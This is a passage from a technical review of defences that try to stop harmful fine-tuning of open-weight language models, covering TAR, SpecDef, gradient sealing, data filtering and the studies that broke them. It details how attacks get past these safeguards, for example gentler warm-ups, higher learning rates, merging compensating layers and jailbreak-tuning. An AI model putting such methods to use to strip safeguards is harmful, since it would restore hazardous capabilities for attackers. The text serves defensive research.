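Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues introduced self-destructing models in 2023, for an older kind of language model. They simulated the attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjusted the weights to keep the attacker's loss high. Later versions are designed so that harmful fine-tuning also damages the model's general ability, which leaves a successful attacker with a useless model.

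Let G be the loss on ordinary text, C its Hessian and H the attacker's loss. One step of harmful fine-tuning with learning rate η changes G by about

−η ∇G · ∇H + ½η² ∇Hᵀ C ∇H

In a tolerant model both terms are small, and the defender wants their sum to be large and positive. The first term is positive when the two gradients point in opposite directions. At a minimum of G, however, ∇G is zero and only the second term remains, so the sum can be large only if the loss on ordinary text curves sharply in the direction the attacker takes.

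Self-destruction safeguards try to remove the model's tolerance to weight changes in harmful directions and keep its tolerance to all others. If this worked, fine-tuning could defeat the safeguard only by also breaking the model. The approach assumes that harmful directions are distinct enough to treat separately. But Ponkshe and colleagues found that harmful and useful training move the weights in overlapping directions, so a model that breaks under harmful fine-tuning might also break under legitimate fine-tuning.

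### Rehearsing the attack with TAR

TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, also rehearses the attack. Tamirisa and colleagues begin with an unlearning step that pushes the model's representations of hazardous text towards fixed random vectors. They then repeat the following cycle 750 times:

1. Copy the current weights and fine-tune the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. At regular points along the way, calculate which change to the copy's weights would make it worse at predicting hazardous text.
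3. Apply the average of these changes to the original weights, together with a change that preserves performance on the retain set.
4. Discard the copy.

The third step is an approximation. An exact calculation would trace how the weights at the end of the attack depend on the weights at the start, which takes too much compute for a large model, so TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift of the weights. SAM makes the same approximation, but for a single step that increases the loss rather than 64 simulated steps of training.

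The simplest way to make the copy's predictions worse is to raise the attacker's loss directly, as Henderson and colleagues had done. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the loss rose sharply in the first few steps of the attack and was low again afterwards. They switched to maximising the entropy of the predictions, which is highest when the model gives every token the same probability. If the model did this across Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, the attacker's loss would be ln 128,000, or about 11.8. Maximising entropy kept the loss high throughout the simulated attack.

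TAR is designed to keep the attacker's loss on a high plateau. The method relies on the plateau extending beyond the 64 rehearsed steps and in directions that the rehearsals did not include. In one test, the attacker's loss stayed above 7 for all 1,000 steps, whereas it fell in under 20 steps for a model protected by an older unlearning method. Shorter rehearsals produced shorter plateaus.

### Closing the route before the model learns

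A developer may also want to stop a model from learning something it does not yet know. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, call this preemptive unlearning. They argue that ordinary unlearning is unsuited to it. One training step changes S by about −η ∇S · g, where S measures the forbidden ability, η is the learning rate and g is the attacker's gradient. Unlearning lowers S but does not limit the product ∇S · g.

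Researchers tested unlearning in advance on a Qwen model with 2 billion weights that had never trained on 20 of the invented authors in the TOFU benchmark. They applied unlearning using four facts about each author, then trained the model on eight other facts about each. A score for reproducing those eight facts rose from 0.112 to 0.326 when the unlearning method was NPO, and from 0.032 to 0.257 when it was RMU.

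Gradient sealing acts on the units inside each layer. A unit passes on positive inputs and nearly blocks negative ones, so almost no gradient flows through it when its input is far below zero. Li and colleagues briefly train a copy of the model on a sample of forbidden text and note which units' inputs rise most. They then train the original model to keep those inputs well below zero on forbidden text while preserving its ordinary abilities.

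The method assumes that the attacker's training will depend on the same units as the rehearsal, and that those units will stay closed. The pilot experiments only partly support the first assumption. Units that changed most in the rehearsal also tended to change most in the later training, with a rank correlation of 0.617. But when Li and colleagues blocked all updates to the top 10% of units in each layer, the model still learned about three quarters as much as it did without the block.

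Training may also reopen a sealed unit. Many current models use the SiLU activation function, whose slope at an input of −5 is about −0.03, so the unit still gets a small gradient, and optimisers like AdamW enlarge small gradients. Li and colleagues report that the full method resists new learning better than existing unlearning methods do, on both TOFU and WMDP. The method dates from September 2026, so outside teams have had little time to test it.

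### TAR's original results

TAR has had far more scrutiny. When Tamirisa and colleagues first released it in August 2024, they reported testing it against 28 attacks and said it resisted as many as 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. The final version of their paper, published in 2025, claims resistance to hundreds of steps, based on up to 26 attacks, most of which ran for 500 steps.

In the final version, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy on WMDP-Bio after the attacks averaged 35.2% with TAR and 64.9% with RMU, compared with 70.5% for the undefended model. TAR did even better in the other two subjects, keeping accuracy close to guessing, at 27.1% in chemical security and 28.6% in cybersecurity.

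The biology average includes some clear failures. Six of the 26 attacks raised accuracy above 50%, and the strongest raised it to 68%, almost the undefended level. Averaging understates the risk because an attacker can choose the strongest attack. Qi and colleagues made this criticism of the first version, in which LoRA fine-tuning had defeated the safeguard but accounted for only two of the 28 attacks, so it barely affected the average.

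TAR also protected best against the kinds of attack it had been trained against. An attack that trained on harmless text first and hazardous text afterwards originally brought accuracy to 58.7%. After Tamirisa and colleagues added a 64-step version of this attack to TAR's training, the full 500-step attack reached only 29.7%. This shows that developers can fix a known weakness, but it gives little assurance about attacks they haven't anticipated.

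TAR helped much less when applied to refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, 63.9% of harmful prompts succeeded against the model with TAR, compared with 72.5% against the ordinary chat model.

### What the re-evaluation changed

In December 2024, Qi and colleagues broke two defences, TAR and RepNoise, by repeating the original attacks. They ran each attack five times on the models the original teams had released, with the training data in a different random order each time.

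Tamirisa and colleagues reported that two of three fine-tuning attacks on TAR failed completely and the third raised WMDP-Bio accuracy to about 45%. In later tests, all three attacks raised accuracy above 60% in at least one of five runs. A model defended with RepNoise originally refused more than 90% of harmful questions, even after an attack with 10,000 examples. In the later tests, the worst of five runs left the model about as harmful as an undefended one at two of the three learning rates tested.

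Repeated testing matters because an attacker needs to succeed only once. If an attack works in 30% of runs, a single test will miss it 70% of the time. Someone who runs it five times has about an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of succeeding at least once.

Some of the original optimism came from errors in software and data. Tamirisa and colleagues later found that a software library had overridden their random seeds, so the test attacks used the data in orders already used in TAR training. After fixing this, they confirmed that results varied at 1,000 steps but found that the plateau was consistent for 500 steps. In the RepNoise study, 75.3% of the test questions also appeared in the data used for training and for the attack. Qi and colleagues repeated that test with separate data and found no significant difference between the defended and undefended models.

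Qi and colleagues then changed small details of the attacks. A standard training program broke both defences more reliably than the original teams' code. For TAR, a more gradual start to training also helped the attack, with about the same amount of computation. The protected model's first few gradients were extremely large, and the researchers suspect that the resulting updates damaged the model. With the more gradual start, the attacker's loss fell smoothly towards zero.

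This suggests that TAR's plateau occurred partly because the attack had already broken the model. Consistent with this, Tamirisa and colleagues had noticed that general accuracy was also low after the attacks that TAR withstood. If so, part of TAR's protection comes from the model breaking under attack, which happens only when the attacker starts too abruptly.

Neither TAR nor RepNoise had removed the knowledge. Fine-tuning on TAR's retain set alone largely restored accuracy on WMDP-Bio, and fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples brought back much of the harmful behaviour that RepNoise was supposed to have erased. Even without fine-tuning, the first released TAR model's accuracy rose from about 25% to more than 45% when the questions were in its usual chat format.

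Tamirisa and colleagues traced that last problem to biology texts accidentally included in the retain set. A corrected model no longer had the problem, but it often produced nonsense when asked basic questions such as "What is microbiology?", and it had lost much of its general ability.

| Test of Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Without TAR | Corrected TAR model |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7% | 55.0% |
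| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4% | 4.8% |
| Difficult reasoning tasks (BBH) | 56.1% | 24.9% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7% | 21.1% |
| Harmful requests answered (HEx-PHI) | 4.3% | 18.8% |

The original evaluation relied on MMLU to measure general ability, and the loss there looks moderate. TAR restricts hazardous knowledge, but training for it also seems to have weakened the model's ordinary refusals (last row).

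### How one learning rate can mislead

When Rosati and colleagues attacked versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control*, the success of TAR and at least one other protection depended on the learning rate. For each rate, the table shows the average number of steps over three runs until accuracy on WMDP-Bio passed 60%, or the final accuracy if it had not passed 60% after about 510 steps. ELM is another unlearning method.

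| Protection | 0.000001 | 0.000005 | 0.000008 | 0.00001 | 0.00003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 120 | 33 | 30 | 23 | 20 |
| RMU | Not reached (56%) | 40 | 33 | 30 | 23 |
| RepNoise | Not reached (47%) | 40 | 30 | 30 | 33 |
| NPO | Not reached (51%) | 66 | 46 | 40 | 46 |
| NPO with SAM | Not reached (46%) | 73 | 46 | 43 | 63 |
| TAR | Not reached (31%) | 126 | 76 | 66 | 66 |

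Five of the six protections appear to withstand the attack at the lowest learning rate, but all six fail within 66 steps at the highest. The lowest rate also exaggerates the differences between methods. ELM fails after 120 steps at that rate and RMU lasts more than 510, but at a rate of 0.00003 they fail after 20 and 23 steps.

Much of the apparent resistance at the lowest learning rate, 0.000001, may come from stopping the attacks too early. The attacks used AdamW, so the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate roughly limits how far a weight can move. When TAR failed at the three middle rates, this product was 0.00063, 0.00061 and 0.00066. If the attack needs about the same movement at the lowest rate, it would take more than 600 steps, but the test stopped at 510.

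The rule is only rough. RMU failed at a product of 0.0002 to 0.0003 at the middle learning rates but survived 0.0005 at the lowest, so a low learning rate can make an attack less efficient as well as slower. An attacker has no reason to choose a low rate, however. The test at a rate of 0.000001 doesn't show whether a safeguard is durable or the attack ran out of steps.

TAR provided some protection. At a learning rate of 0.00001, it took about three times as many steps to break as ELM, although ELM started from a lower accuracy. That difference of 43 steps is small for a safeguard that reduces general ability so much. A model trained from the start on filtered text lasted longer, taking 126 steps to break even at the highest learning rate. Rosati and colleagues' own method, SpecDef, made the attacked model collapse at every learning rate, though they also prove a limit on what such methods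 can achieve.

### Wider tests of models and defences

These comparisons concern hazardous knowledge, while *TamperBench* tests whether models keep refusing harmful requests, and covers more attacks and defences. Hossain and colleagues scored each answer from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more willing, specific and convincing answers. Even when attacks were limited to a 10% loss of general ability, the most damaging of the nine raised the average score above 0.74 for each of the 21 models.

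The most damaging attack on 14 of the 21 models was a form of jailbreak-tuning, which combines harmful fine-tuning with prompts meant to get around refusals. It averaged 0.84, but plain harmful fine-tuning was almost as effective, at 0.82 when it changed all the weights and 0.81 with LoRA, so an attacker does not need a sophisticated method. In smaller tests, models with 32 and 70 billion weights were about as easy to tamper with as those with 8 billion.

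Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other teams had built to resist tampering. Only TAR lowered the worst-case score noticeably, by 0.12. But before any attack, the TAR model scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Some of its answers were in the wrong format, but it also got more questions wrong. The 10% limit is measured from this lower score, so both the attacker and everyone else end up with a much weaker model.

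Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models. Four of them, including a self-destructing method called SDD, left average harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended model's on two of the three models. Two others ruined the Llama models' general ability while leaving most of the harmfulness. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. TAR's designers had reported only modest gains for refusals, so this test is less favourable to it than WMDP.

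### What a convincing test has to include

A test has to combine safety and general ability somehow, and the choice affects the result. *TamperTest* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) measures both every 100 steps during an attack, multiplies them, and averages the product over the attack. This rewards a safeguard that lasts 400 steps over one that fails at step 50, even if their final scores are the same. TAR came last of eleven models, with an average safety of 0.917 but an average general ability of only 0.144.

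Dahlgren and Muhamed define safety as the error rate on WMDP-Bio, so the safety score of 0.917 means an accuracy of about 8%, far below the 25% expected from guessing. The model was probably too damaged to give usable answers. A perfect self-destructing model would also rank near the bottom on their score, because it is supposed to lose its ability during a harmful attack. Measuring usefulness before the attack and after harmless fine-tuning would separate the loss to honest users from the loss to the attacker. TAR passed one test of harmless fine-tuning. Training on economics texts raised its score on economics questions from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its WMDP-Bio accuracy rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%.

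Qi and colleagues recommend that developers state which weight changes a safeguard should survive, then design attacks against that particular safeguard, because a fixed list of attacks is not enough. They found the gentler attack on TAR by examining why the original attacks had failed. They also recommend repeating runs, using several measures of harm and ability, and reporting the worst result as well as the average. A safeguard that resists fine-tuning may still fail against attacks that need no training. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports that safeguards built against fine-tuning, including a self-destructive one, remain brittle to such attacks.

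A defence that resists only weak attacks can still be useful if it is tested against the kind of attack it is meant to resist. Hossain and colleagues tried a much weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful data, and adjusted the defences' settings to resist it. One of these defences, Booster, reduced Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full-strength LoRA attack, every defended model in the same experiment still scored at least 0.82. Booster might therefore protect a company whose customers fine-tune on data containing a few harmful examples, but not a model that a determined attacker has downloaded.

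## Can weights be rewritten so that the model behaves the same but is harder to fine-tune?

A developer can rewrite a model's weights so that its outputs stay the same but ordinary fine-tuning makes the model collapse. Researchers call this a function-preserving reparameterisation. Unlike TAR, it leaves almost all of the model's general ability intact. However, an attacker who understands the rewriting can undo it, and the effort required grows slowly even when the rewriting is extreme.

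### One model, many sets of weights

The toy model from earlier outputs a·b·x. Multiplying a by 10 and dividing b by 10 leaves the product ab unchanged, so every output stays the same. Suppose the released model has weights (1, 1) and an attacker wants ab = 2. The attacker's loss is ½(ab − 2)², and its slope is (ab − 2)b with respect to a and (ab − 2)a with respect to b.

| | Weights (1, 1) | Weights (10, 0.1) |
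|---|---|---|
| Output | x | x |
| Slopes along a and b | −1 and −1 | −0.1 and −10 |
| Curvatures along a and b | 1 and 1 | 0.01 and 100 |
| Distance from (1, 1) | 0 | 9.04 |
| Steps until ab reaches 1.9, learning rate 0.01 | 73 | 1 |
| Steps until ab reaches 1.9, learning rate 0.1 | 7 | Never (training diverges) |

The rewritten model withstands the attack at a learning rate of 0.1, but falls 73 times as fast at 0.01.

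In 2017, Laurent Dinh and colleagues used rescalings like these to challenge the idea that flatness explains why networks handle new data well. The two models in the table would do equally well on any new data, yet one is 100 times as sharp as the other, and larger rescaling factors would widen the gap without limit. Raw sharpness therefore can't explain how well a network generalises.

The same trick works in large networks. Many use units that pass on positive inputs unchanged and block negative ones, so multiplying the weights into a unit by a positive factor and dividing the weights out of it by the same factor leaves the network's output unchanged. Language models also compare tokens by multiplying a "query" from one with a "key" from another, and scaling all queries up and all keys down by the same factor leaves every product unchanged.

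Tolerance to random noise changes too. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each weight typically shifts ab by 0.014 at (1, 1) and by 0.1 at (10, 0.1). So the width of a model's basin depends partly on how its weights are written, not only on what the model has learned.

### What a rewriting does to gradient descent

The effect on training follows a general rule, which Rosati and colleagues prove in *Removing Information Content*. Let A be an invertible matrix that turns the old weights θ into new weights Aθ, and suppose that L(Aθ) = L(θ) for every θ. Differentiating both sides gives

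∇L(Aθ) = A⁻ᵀ ∇L(θ)

where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse of A. A step of gradient descent on the new weights is therefore

Aθₜ₊₁ = Aθₜ − η A⁻ᵀ ∇L(θₜ)

and multiplying by A⁻¹ shows what this step does to the old weights:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η A⁻¹A⁻ᵀ ∇L(θₜ)

The matrix A⁻¹A⁻ᵀ is a preconditioner, which rescales the gradient before each step. In the toy model, A multiplies a by 10 and b by 1/10, so the preconditioner multiplies the slope for a by 1/100 and the slope for b by 100. Training the rewritten model is the same as training the original with a learning rate 100 times lower for a and 100 times higher for b. At a learning rate of 0.01, the effective rate for b is 1, and one step takes b from 1 to 2.

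The rule holds exactly for plain gradient descent, at every step of training. AdamW behaves differently because its steps are about the same size however large the gradient is. In terms of the old weights, AdamW would move *a* about 10 times less and *b* about 10 times more. If the attacker trains only weights that the rewriting didn't change, the gradients for those weights stay the same.

Rosati and colleagues tried a rewriting on BERT-Tiny, a very small language model. They taught it a task, then unlearned the task until accuracy fell from 91.7% to 53.4%, close to guessing. Retraining took 252 steps on average to bring the ability back, whereas a model that had never learned the task needed only about 75. This looks like durable unlearning, although the comparison model was also worse at other things. In one of the three runs, they then rescaled the queries and keys of the unlearned model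 by a factor of 32. Its outputs stayed the same, but recovery took 25 steps instead of 280, with the same training batches and the same choice of learning rates. (A similar rescaling can change how resistant models trained on filtered data appear to be.)

Neither distance nor sharpness alone can guarantee that a safeguard will hold, because rewriting the weights can increase both and still leave the attacker a faster route. Other measures stay the same however the weights are rewritten, such as the mutual information between the weights and the removed facts, which Deeb and Roger used to define removal. Rosati and colleagues prove that such a measure cannot guarantee a longer recovery time than that of the equivalent weights that allow the fastest recovery. A guarantee would have to limit how much progress an attack can make, including an attack that starts by rewriting the weights.

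### Making every learning rate fail

In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control*, Rosati and colleagues rewrite the weights as a defence called SpecDef. It exploits the limit that the loss's largest curvature sets on the learning rate. If the learning rate exceeds 2 divided by that curvature, each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther from it than it started, so training diverges.

If the largest curvature is a million, the learning rate has to stay below 0.000002 for training to be stable. In a direction with a curvature of 1, each step then covers at most 0.0002% of the remaining distance, and cutting that distance to a hundredth takes about 2.3 million steps. Real models also stop learning when the rate is too low, below about 0.000001 for many language models, because the updates become too small to have any numerical effect. With enough curvature, no learning rate is both low enough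 to be stable and high enough to work.

SpecDef raises the curvature by increasing singular values of the weight matrices, which are the factors by which a matrix stretches its inputs along different directions. For example, if a model outputs a·b·c·x, the second derivative of its output with respect to a and c is bx, so a larger b increases this curvature. Rosati and colleagues prove a similar result for deep networks, where the largest curvature is at least the largest singular value of a weight matrix multiplied by terms for the surrounding layers, including how well their directions line up. Poor alignment weakens this bound, so SpecDef alters several layers and several singular values in each.

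Any matrix W can be written as UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the singular values and U and V hold the directions. Let T multiply the chosen singular values by α and leave the rest alone. SpecDef replaces W by W′ and adds a compensating layer C straight after it:

W′ = U T Σ Vᵀ,  C = U T⁻¹ Uᵀ,  so that C W′ = U Σ Vᵀ = W

The compensating layer shrinks exactly the directions that W′ stretches, and no other operation comes between the two, so the model's outputs stay the same. The method needs no training, and rewriting ten layers of OpenAI's 20-billion-weight open model took less than 15 seconds.

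Rosati and colleagues applied SpecDef to a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had unlearned hazardous biology. They scaled the 25 largest singular values in each of five randomly chosen layers, then attacked the model with AdamW. Each attack ended when accuracy on WMDP-Bio passed 60% or when the model collapsed (its perplexity doubled). The table gives averages over three runs.

| Learning rate | No rewriting | α = 1,000 | α = 10,000 |
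|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 60% after 120 steps | At least one run collapsed; average accuracy 42% | Collapse after 13 steps |
| 0.000005 | 60% after 33 steps | Collapse after 26 steps | Collapse after 10 steps |
| 0.00001 | 60% after 26 steps | Collapse after 16 steps | Collapse after 10 steps |
| 0.00003 | 60% after 33 steps | Collapse after 10 steps | Collapse after 10 steps |

Before any attack, the rewriting barely changed the model's usefulness, and even with α at one billion, scores on four tests of general ability changed by at most one point. The 20-billion-weight model gave similar results against LoRA. Without SpecDef, the attack succeeded after 193 to 580 steps, depending on the learning rate, but with α at 10,000, every run collapsed within 10 steps.

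Smaller factors can help the attacker, as in the toy model. With α at 1,000 and the lowest of three learning rates, the 20-billion-weight model reached an average score of 67% after 16 steps, instead of 580 without SpecDef, although at least one run collapsed. Fine-tuning Llama on harmful requests at the lowest rate took 33 steps instead of 293. Rosati and colleagues explain that larger gradients speed up training as long as the steps don't diverge. Protecting refusals took a larger factor than protecting unlearned knowledge, because only a factor of one million made every harmful fine-tuning run collapse at every learning rate.

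They also tried three optimisers that account for curvature and so might cope with a sharp landscape. The most effective, Muon, still failed in every run once α reached 100,000.

SpecDef blocks all fine-tuning, harmless or not, which is a serious drawback for honest users. When Rosati and colleagues tried rounding the rewritten weights as a possible attack, the model stopped working. Rounding them to save memory would probably break the model too. In effect, SpecDef removes the model's tolerance to weight changes without altering its behavior.

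### What it costs to undo

SpecDef makes no attempt to hide the compensating layers, and an attacker who recognises them can combine them with their neighbours. Hiding them would not make the defence secure either. Rosati and colleagues prove that an attacker can always trade a large singular value for a deeper model. If M is the largest singular value in any of a model's n weight matrices, then

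adding at most (k − 1)·n layers is enough to bring M down to M^(1/k)

The result is a model about k times as deep that computes the same thing. If M is 10,000, a model twice as deep reduces it to 100, and one four times as deep reduces it to 10. The depth needed to reduce M to 10 grows only with the logarithm of M, so if a defender squares M from 10,000 to 100 million, the attacker has to increase k from 4 to 8.

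Experiments agree with this law. When Rosati and colleagues protected a single layer of Llama-3.1-8B, one extra layer was enough to overcome a factor of 100,000, two to overcome a million and three to overcome a billion. Under the formula, the extra layers reduce these factors to about 316, 100 and 178, respectively. All attacks that left the factor at 1,000 or more failed.

Fine-tuning takes more memory and compute when every layer is protected, because the effects of moderate stretching multiply across layers. Rosati and colleagues tested this on SmolLM2, a chat model with 360 million weights whose refusals normally disappear within 10 steps of fine-tuning. With a factor of 10 million in every layer, the attacker had to train a model of about 5 billion weights. Memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds, which many home computers could still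 handle.

A second theorem shows which defences the law above covers. If the training data is bounded and the parts of the network other than the weight matrices cannot amplify changes without limit, then only the weight matrices can make the curvature grow without limit. The law therefore applies to any defence that keeps the outputs nearly the same and slows training by raising the largest curvature. The result extends to transformers, the usual design for language models, under some further technical conditions.

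The theorems don't quite support the broader claim by Rosati and colleagues that any method of maximising training time on harmful data is open to this attack. BECON, for example, works partly by making the gradient on harmful text small, but it changes what the model computes, so it doesn't fit the theorem's definition. Longer attacks still got past BECON, and Nguyen and colleagues report a clear trade-off between its resistance and the model's general performance. The theorem also doesn't cover defences that make each training step take more compute or that rely on special hardware or encryption. Because it gives an amount of work that is enough for an attack to succeed, it doesn't rule out attacks that need less.

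### Slowing only the harmful training

A more selective defence would raise the curvature only for harmful data. For example, a toy model with two inputs could output a₁b₁x₁ + a₂b₂x₂, where harmful examples use only x₁ and harmless ones use only x₂. Rescaling a₁ and b₁ would then change how the model trains on harmful examples but not on harmless ones.

Rosati, Dadsetan and colleagues took up this idea in July 2026 in *Distribution-Specific Curvature Control with Finite-Sample Guarantees for Open-Weight Safety*. The paper describes a curvature intervention that preserves the model's function. Its guarantees are meant to hold when the defender has only a limited sample of the data in question, but they depend on specified assumptions about the attack. Those assumptions matter because the attacker chooses both the data and the optimiser. The overlap that Ponkshe and colleagues found between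 harmful and useful training would also limit how selective such a defence can be. If the defence works by raising singular values, the law of cost presumably applies to it too.

### Making each training step more expensive

Simple rescalings are easy to reverse, because anyone who inspects the weights can see that some are unusually large and others small. A rewriting found by training might be harder to recognise. Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, looked for one in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. They rewarded either distance from the original weights or sharpness, and penalised any change in the outputs. None of the 29 penalty strengths they tried at three learning rates produced weights that were much further away or much sharper and still computed the same function. Gradient descent did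 not find such weights, even though rescaling produces them without changing the function at all.

Sakamoto and colleagues therefore made each training step require more memory or computation instead. Each layer of a language model contains a block called an MLP, which processes every token separately. They replaced each MLP with a chain of 140 to 150 thin layers that has about the same number of weights and closely imitates the original. A user who only runs the model can discard the result of each thin layer as soon as the next one has used it, but training has to store or recalculate these results because the gradient depends on them.

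They assume the attacker has the weights and fully knows the method, but lacks the computing power to train or copy a comparable model. They tested the lock on Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion weights, by fine-tuning it on Wikipedia articles at four learning rates. The locked model never matched the original's best result, and reaching its own best result took at least 6.4 times the computation the original needed to get equally far. Training diverged at the highest learning rate.

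The imitation was not perfect, and the model's MMLU score fell from 40.3% to 36.8%. Honest users also pay the higher training cost. A factor of 6.4 may not be much of an obstacle to a determined attacker, since it would raise the cost of a long attack from the tens of dollars that Casper and colleagues estimated to several hundred at most. Someone could also convert the thin layers back into ordinary blocks. Sakamoto and colleagues found that this costs about as much as locking the model did, but one person could do it and share the result.

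### Rewriting weights to protect privacy

Rewriting can also protect the people whose data a model has forgotten. Maheri, Cadet and colleagues (2025), in *WARP*, consider an attacker who has the models from before and after unlearning. This attacker wants to find out whether a certain photograph was in the forget set, or even to reconstruct it. If unlearning took one step of gradient ascent on a single photograph, the difference between the two models is

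θ_unlearned − θ_original = η ∇ℓ(photograph)

where ℓ is the training loss. The attacker can then search for an image that produces this gradient. Real unlearning takes many steps and mixes in gradients from the retain set, but Maheri and colleagues found that attackers can filter out much of that interference.

WARP moves the weights so that the difference reveals less. It looks for new weights θ′ that minimise

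the sum of ‖∇ℓ‖² over the forget set − β ‖θ′ − θ‖²

while the loss on the retain set rises by no more than a small amount. The first term shrinks the gradients of the forgotten examples, and the second rewards distance from the old weights, with β setting its importance. In its main version, WARP changes each layer only in ways that barely affect the layer's response to retain data. The model's predictions on other inputs may change, so this is not an exact rewriting like SpecDef.

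Maheri and colleagues tested WARP with six unlearning methods on three sets of photographs. It reduced the attacker's advantage by up to 64% when the attacker saw only the model's outputs, and by up to 92% when the attacker could inspect the weights. Distance between the original and unlearned weights helps here because the attacker learns by comparing them. That distance would not stop someone who wants the forgotten ability back, since that person already has the original model.

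### Training for slow relearning

Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, aim at the relearning attacker directly, but they change the model's function instead of preserving it. They assume that the attacker fine-tunes on the forget set, and measure the delay as

the sum over training steps t of L(θₜ) − L_best

where L is the loss on the forget set and L_best is the lowest loss the attacker could reach. Recovery time depends only on when the loss crosses a threshold, whereas this measure adds up how far the attacker is from the goal at every step.

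Tran and Woo's method raises the loss on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set, as ordinary unlearning does. At each step it also shrinks all the weights slightly and mixes in fresh random ones. If every step kept 99.9% of each weight's value, about 37% of the original value would remain after 1,000 steps, apart from what training restores. This resembles the weight distortion that Siddiqui and colleagues used on image classifiers. Tran and Woo report that their method resists relearning better than earlier ones in image classification and image generation.

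The theory behind it is less convincing. For bowl-shaped losses and gradient descent with a learning rate of 1/λmax, Tran and Woo prove that

delay ≤ (λmax / λmin) · (L(θ₀) − L_best)

where λmax and λmin are the largest and smallest curvatures at the released weights θ₀. They take this as a reason to increase both factors on the right. But the formula is an upper limit, and raising an upper limit does not force the delay itself to rise. In the toy model with weights (10, 0.1), the ratio of curvatures is 10,000 and the loss starts at 0.5, so the formula would allow a delay of 5,000. At a learning rate of 1/100, the attack succeeds in one step and the actual delay is about 0.5. The toy model's loss is not bowl-shaped everywhere, but a bowl allows the same thing if the attacker only has to move along its steepest direction.

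## Does it help to keep the knowledge out of the weights from the start?

Leaving dangerous material out of a model's training data makes the knowledge harder to restore than unlearning it afterwards does, but an attacker can still teach it to the model. Researchers disagree about how much harder. Filtered models have resisted retraining for anywhere from about a hundred steps to at least 10,000, depending on the attack and what counts as success. A developer can also suppress the knowledge during pretraining, or train a new network on the outputs of an unlearned one.

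### Filtering the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats. The filter has two stages. The first searches each document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model compiled from the 24,453 documents that accompany WMDP-Bio. More than 90% of the training documents contain too few of these terms to go on to the second stage. There, a small classifier removes the documents it rates as probably unsafe. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

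The strong version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed everything the blocklist caught, which was 8.42% of the main training documents and 9.36% of those in a final stage with higher-quality text. The weak version used the classifier in the final stage only, and removed 4.96% of the documents there. Every model trained on 550 billion tokens, so the filtered models saw some text twice.

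The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, but no better than guessing on questions about biological threats that didn't list answer options. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned them on the documents used to build the blocklist, for about 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. The filtered models' scores rose but stayed well below those of the unfiltered model. Fine-tuning on unrelated text, in this case Wikipedia articles, quickly brought back the knowledge suppressed by Circuit Breakers, a method that scrambles a model's internal activity on hazardous text. It had no effect on the filtered models' scores, because they had little such knowledge to bring back.

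The 10,000-step figure is specific to this attack, which used a learning rate of 0.00002. In the tests at several learning rates described earlier, a filtered model scored above 60% on WMDP-Bio after 126 steps at a rate of 0.00003. The rates are similar, so most of the difference in steps must come from other details, such as the attacker's training data.

### What a filtered model can still do

A model trained on filtered data can still use information that the user supplies. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions with the help of a language model, each based on the abstract of a scientific paper. The filtered models answered well when the abstract was in the prompt. Adding Circuit Breakers prevented this, but none of the models withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied text.

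They also accept that 10,000 steps is not many, because an attacker can easily run more. They expect good training data to be harder to get, since making the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and truly hazardous data would require more expertise. But nobody knows how much of that effort an attacker could skip and still succeed. The experiments also covered only one model size and one subject, and none of the models had instruction training.

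Filtering training data seems to work better for some kinds of harm than for others. Casper and colleagues conclude in their survey that it can durably remove whole fields of science or engineering, but not some narrower scientific topics or simple tendencies such as toxicity, which requires no specialist knowledge. The survey also cites a test in which filtering did not work for OpenAI's gpt-oss. The reason is unclear because developers rarely report how much data they removed. Filtering may be especially difficult for cybersecurity, since attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

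### Filtering words instead of documents

A harmless document can contain a few dangerous sentences, and a filter that works on whole documents must either keep those sentences or discard the harmless text with them. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, because small models have too little dangerous knowledge for filtering to show an effect. They marked medical tokens with a classifier and replaced each one with a placeholder during training.

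They calculated that an unfiltered model would need only about 1/7,000 as much computation to predict medical text as well as their largest filtered model, which had 1.8 billion weights. With document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew.

These ratios measure how little medicine a model picks up from other text, but an attacker would train it on medical text. Rathi and Radford tested how quickly the models learn from such text by fine-tuning them on medical papers until they matched the unfiltered model. The model with token filtering needed 13 times as much text as one that had unlearned medicine with RMU, but the model with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as much. O'Brien and colleagues report that filtering documents has an advantage of more than ten times over methods applied after training. The two studies measured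 different things, so neither the 1.5 nor the tenfold figure is a general estimate.

### Suppressing the knowledge during pretraining

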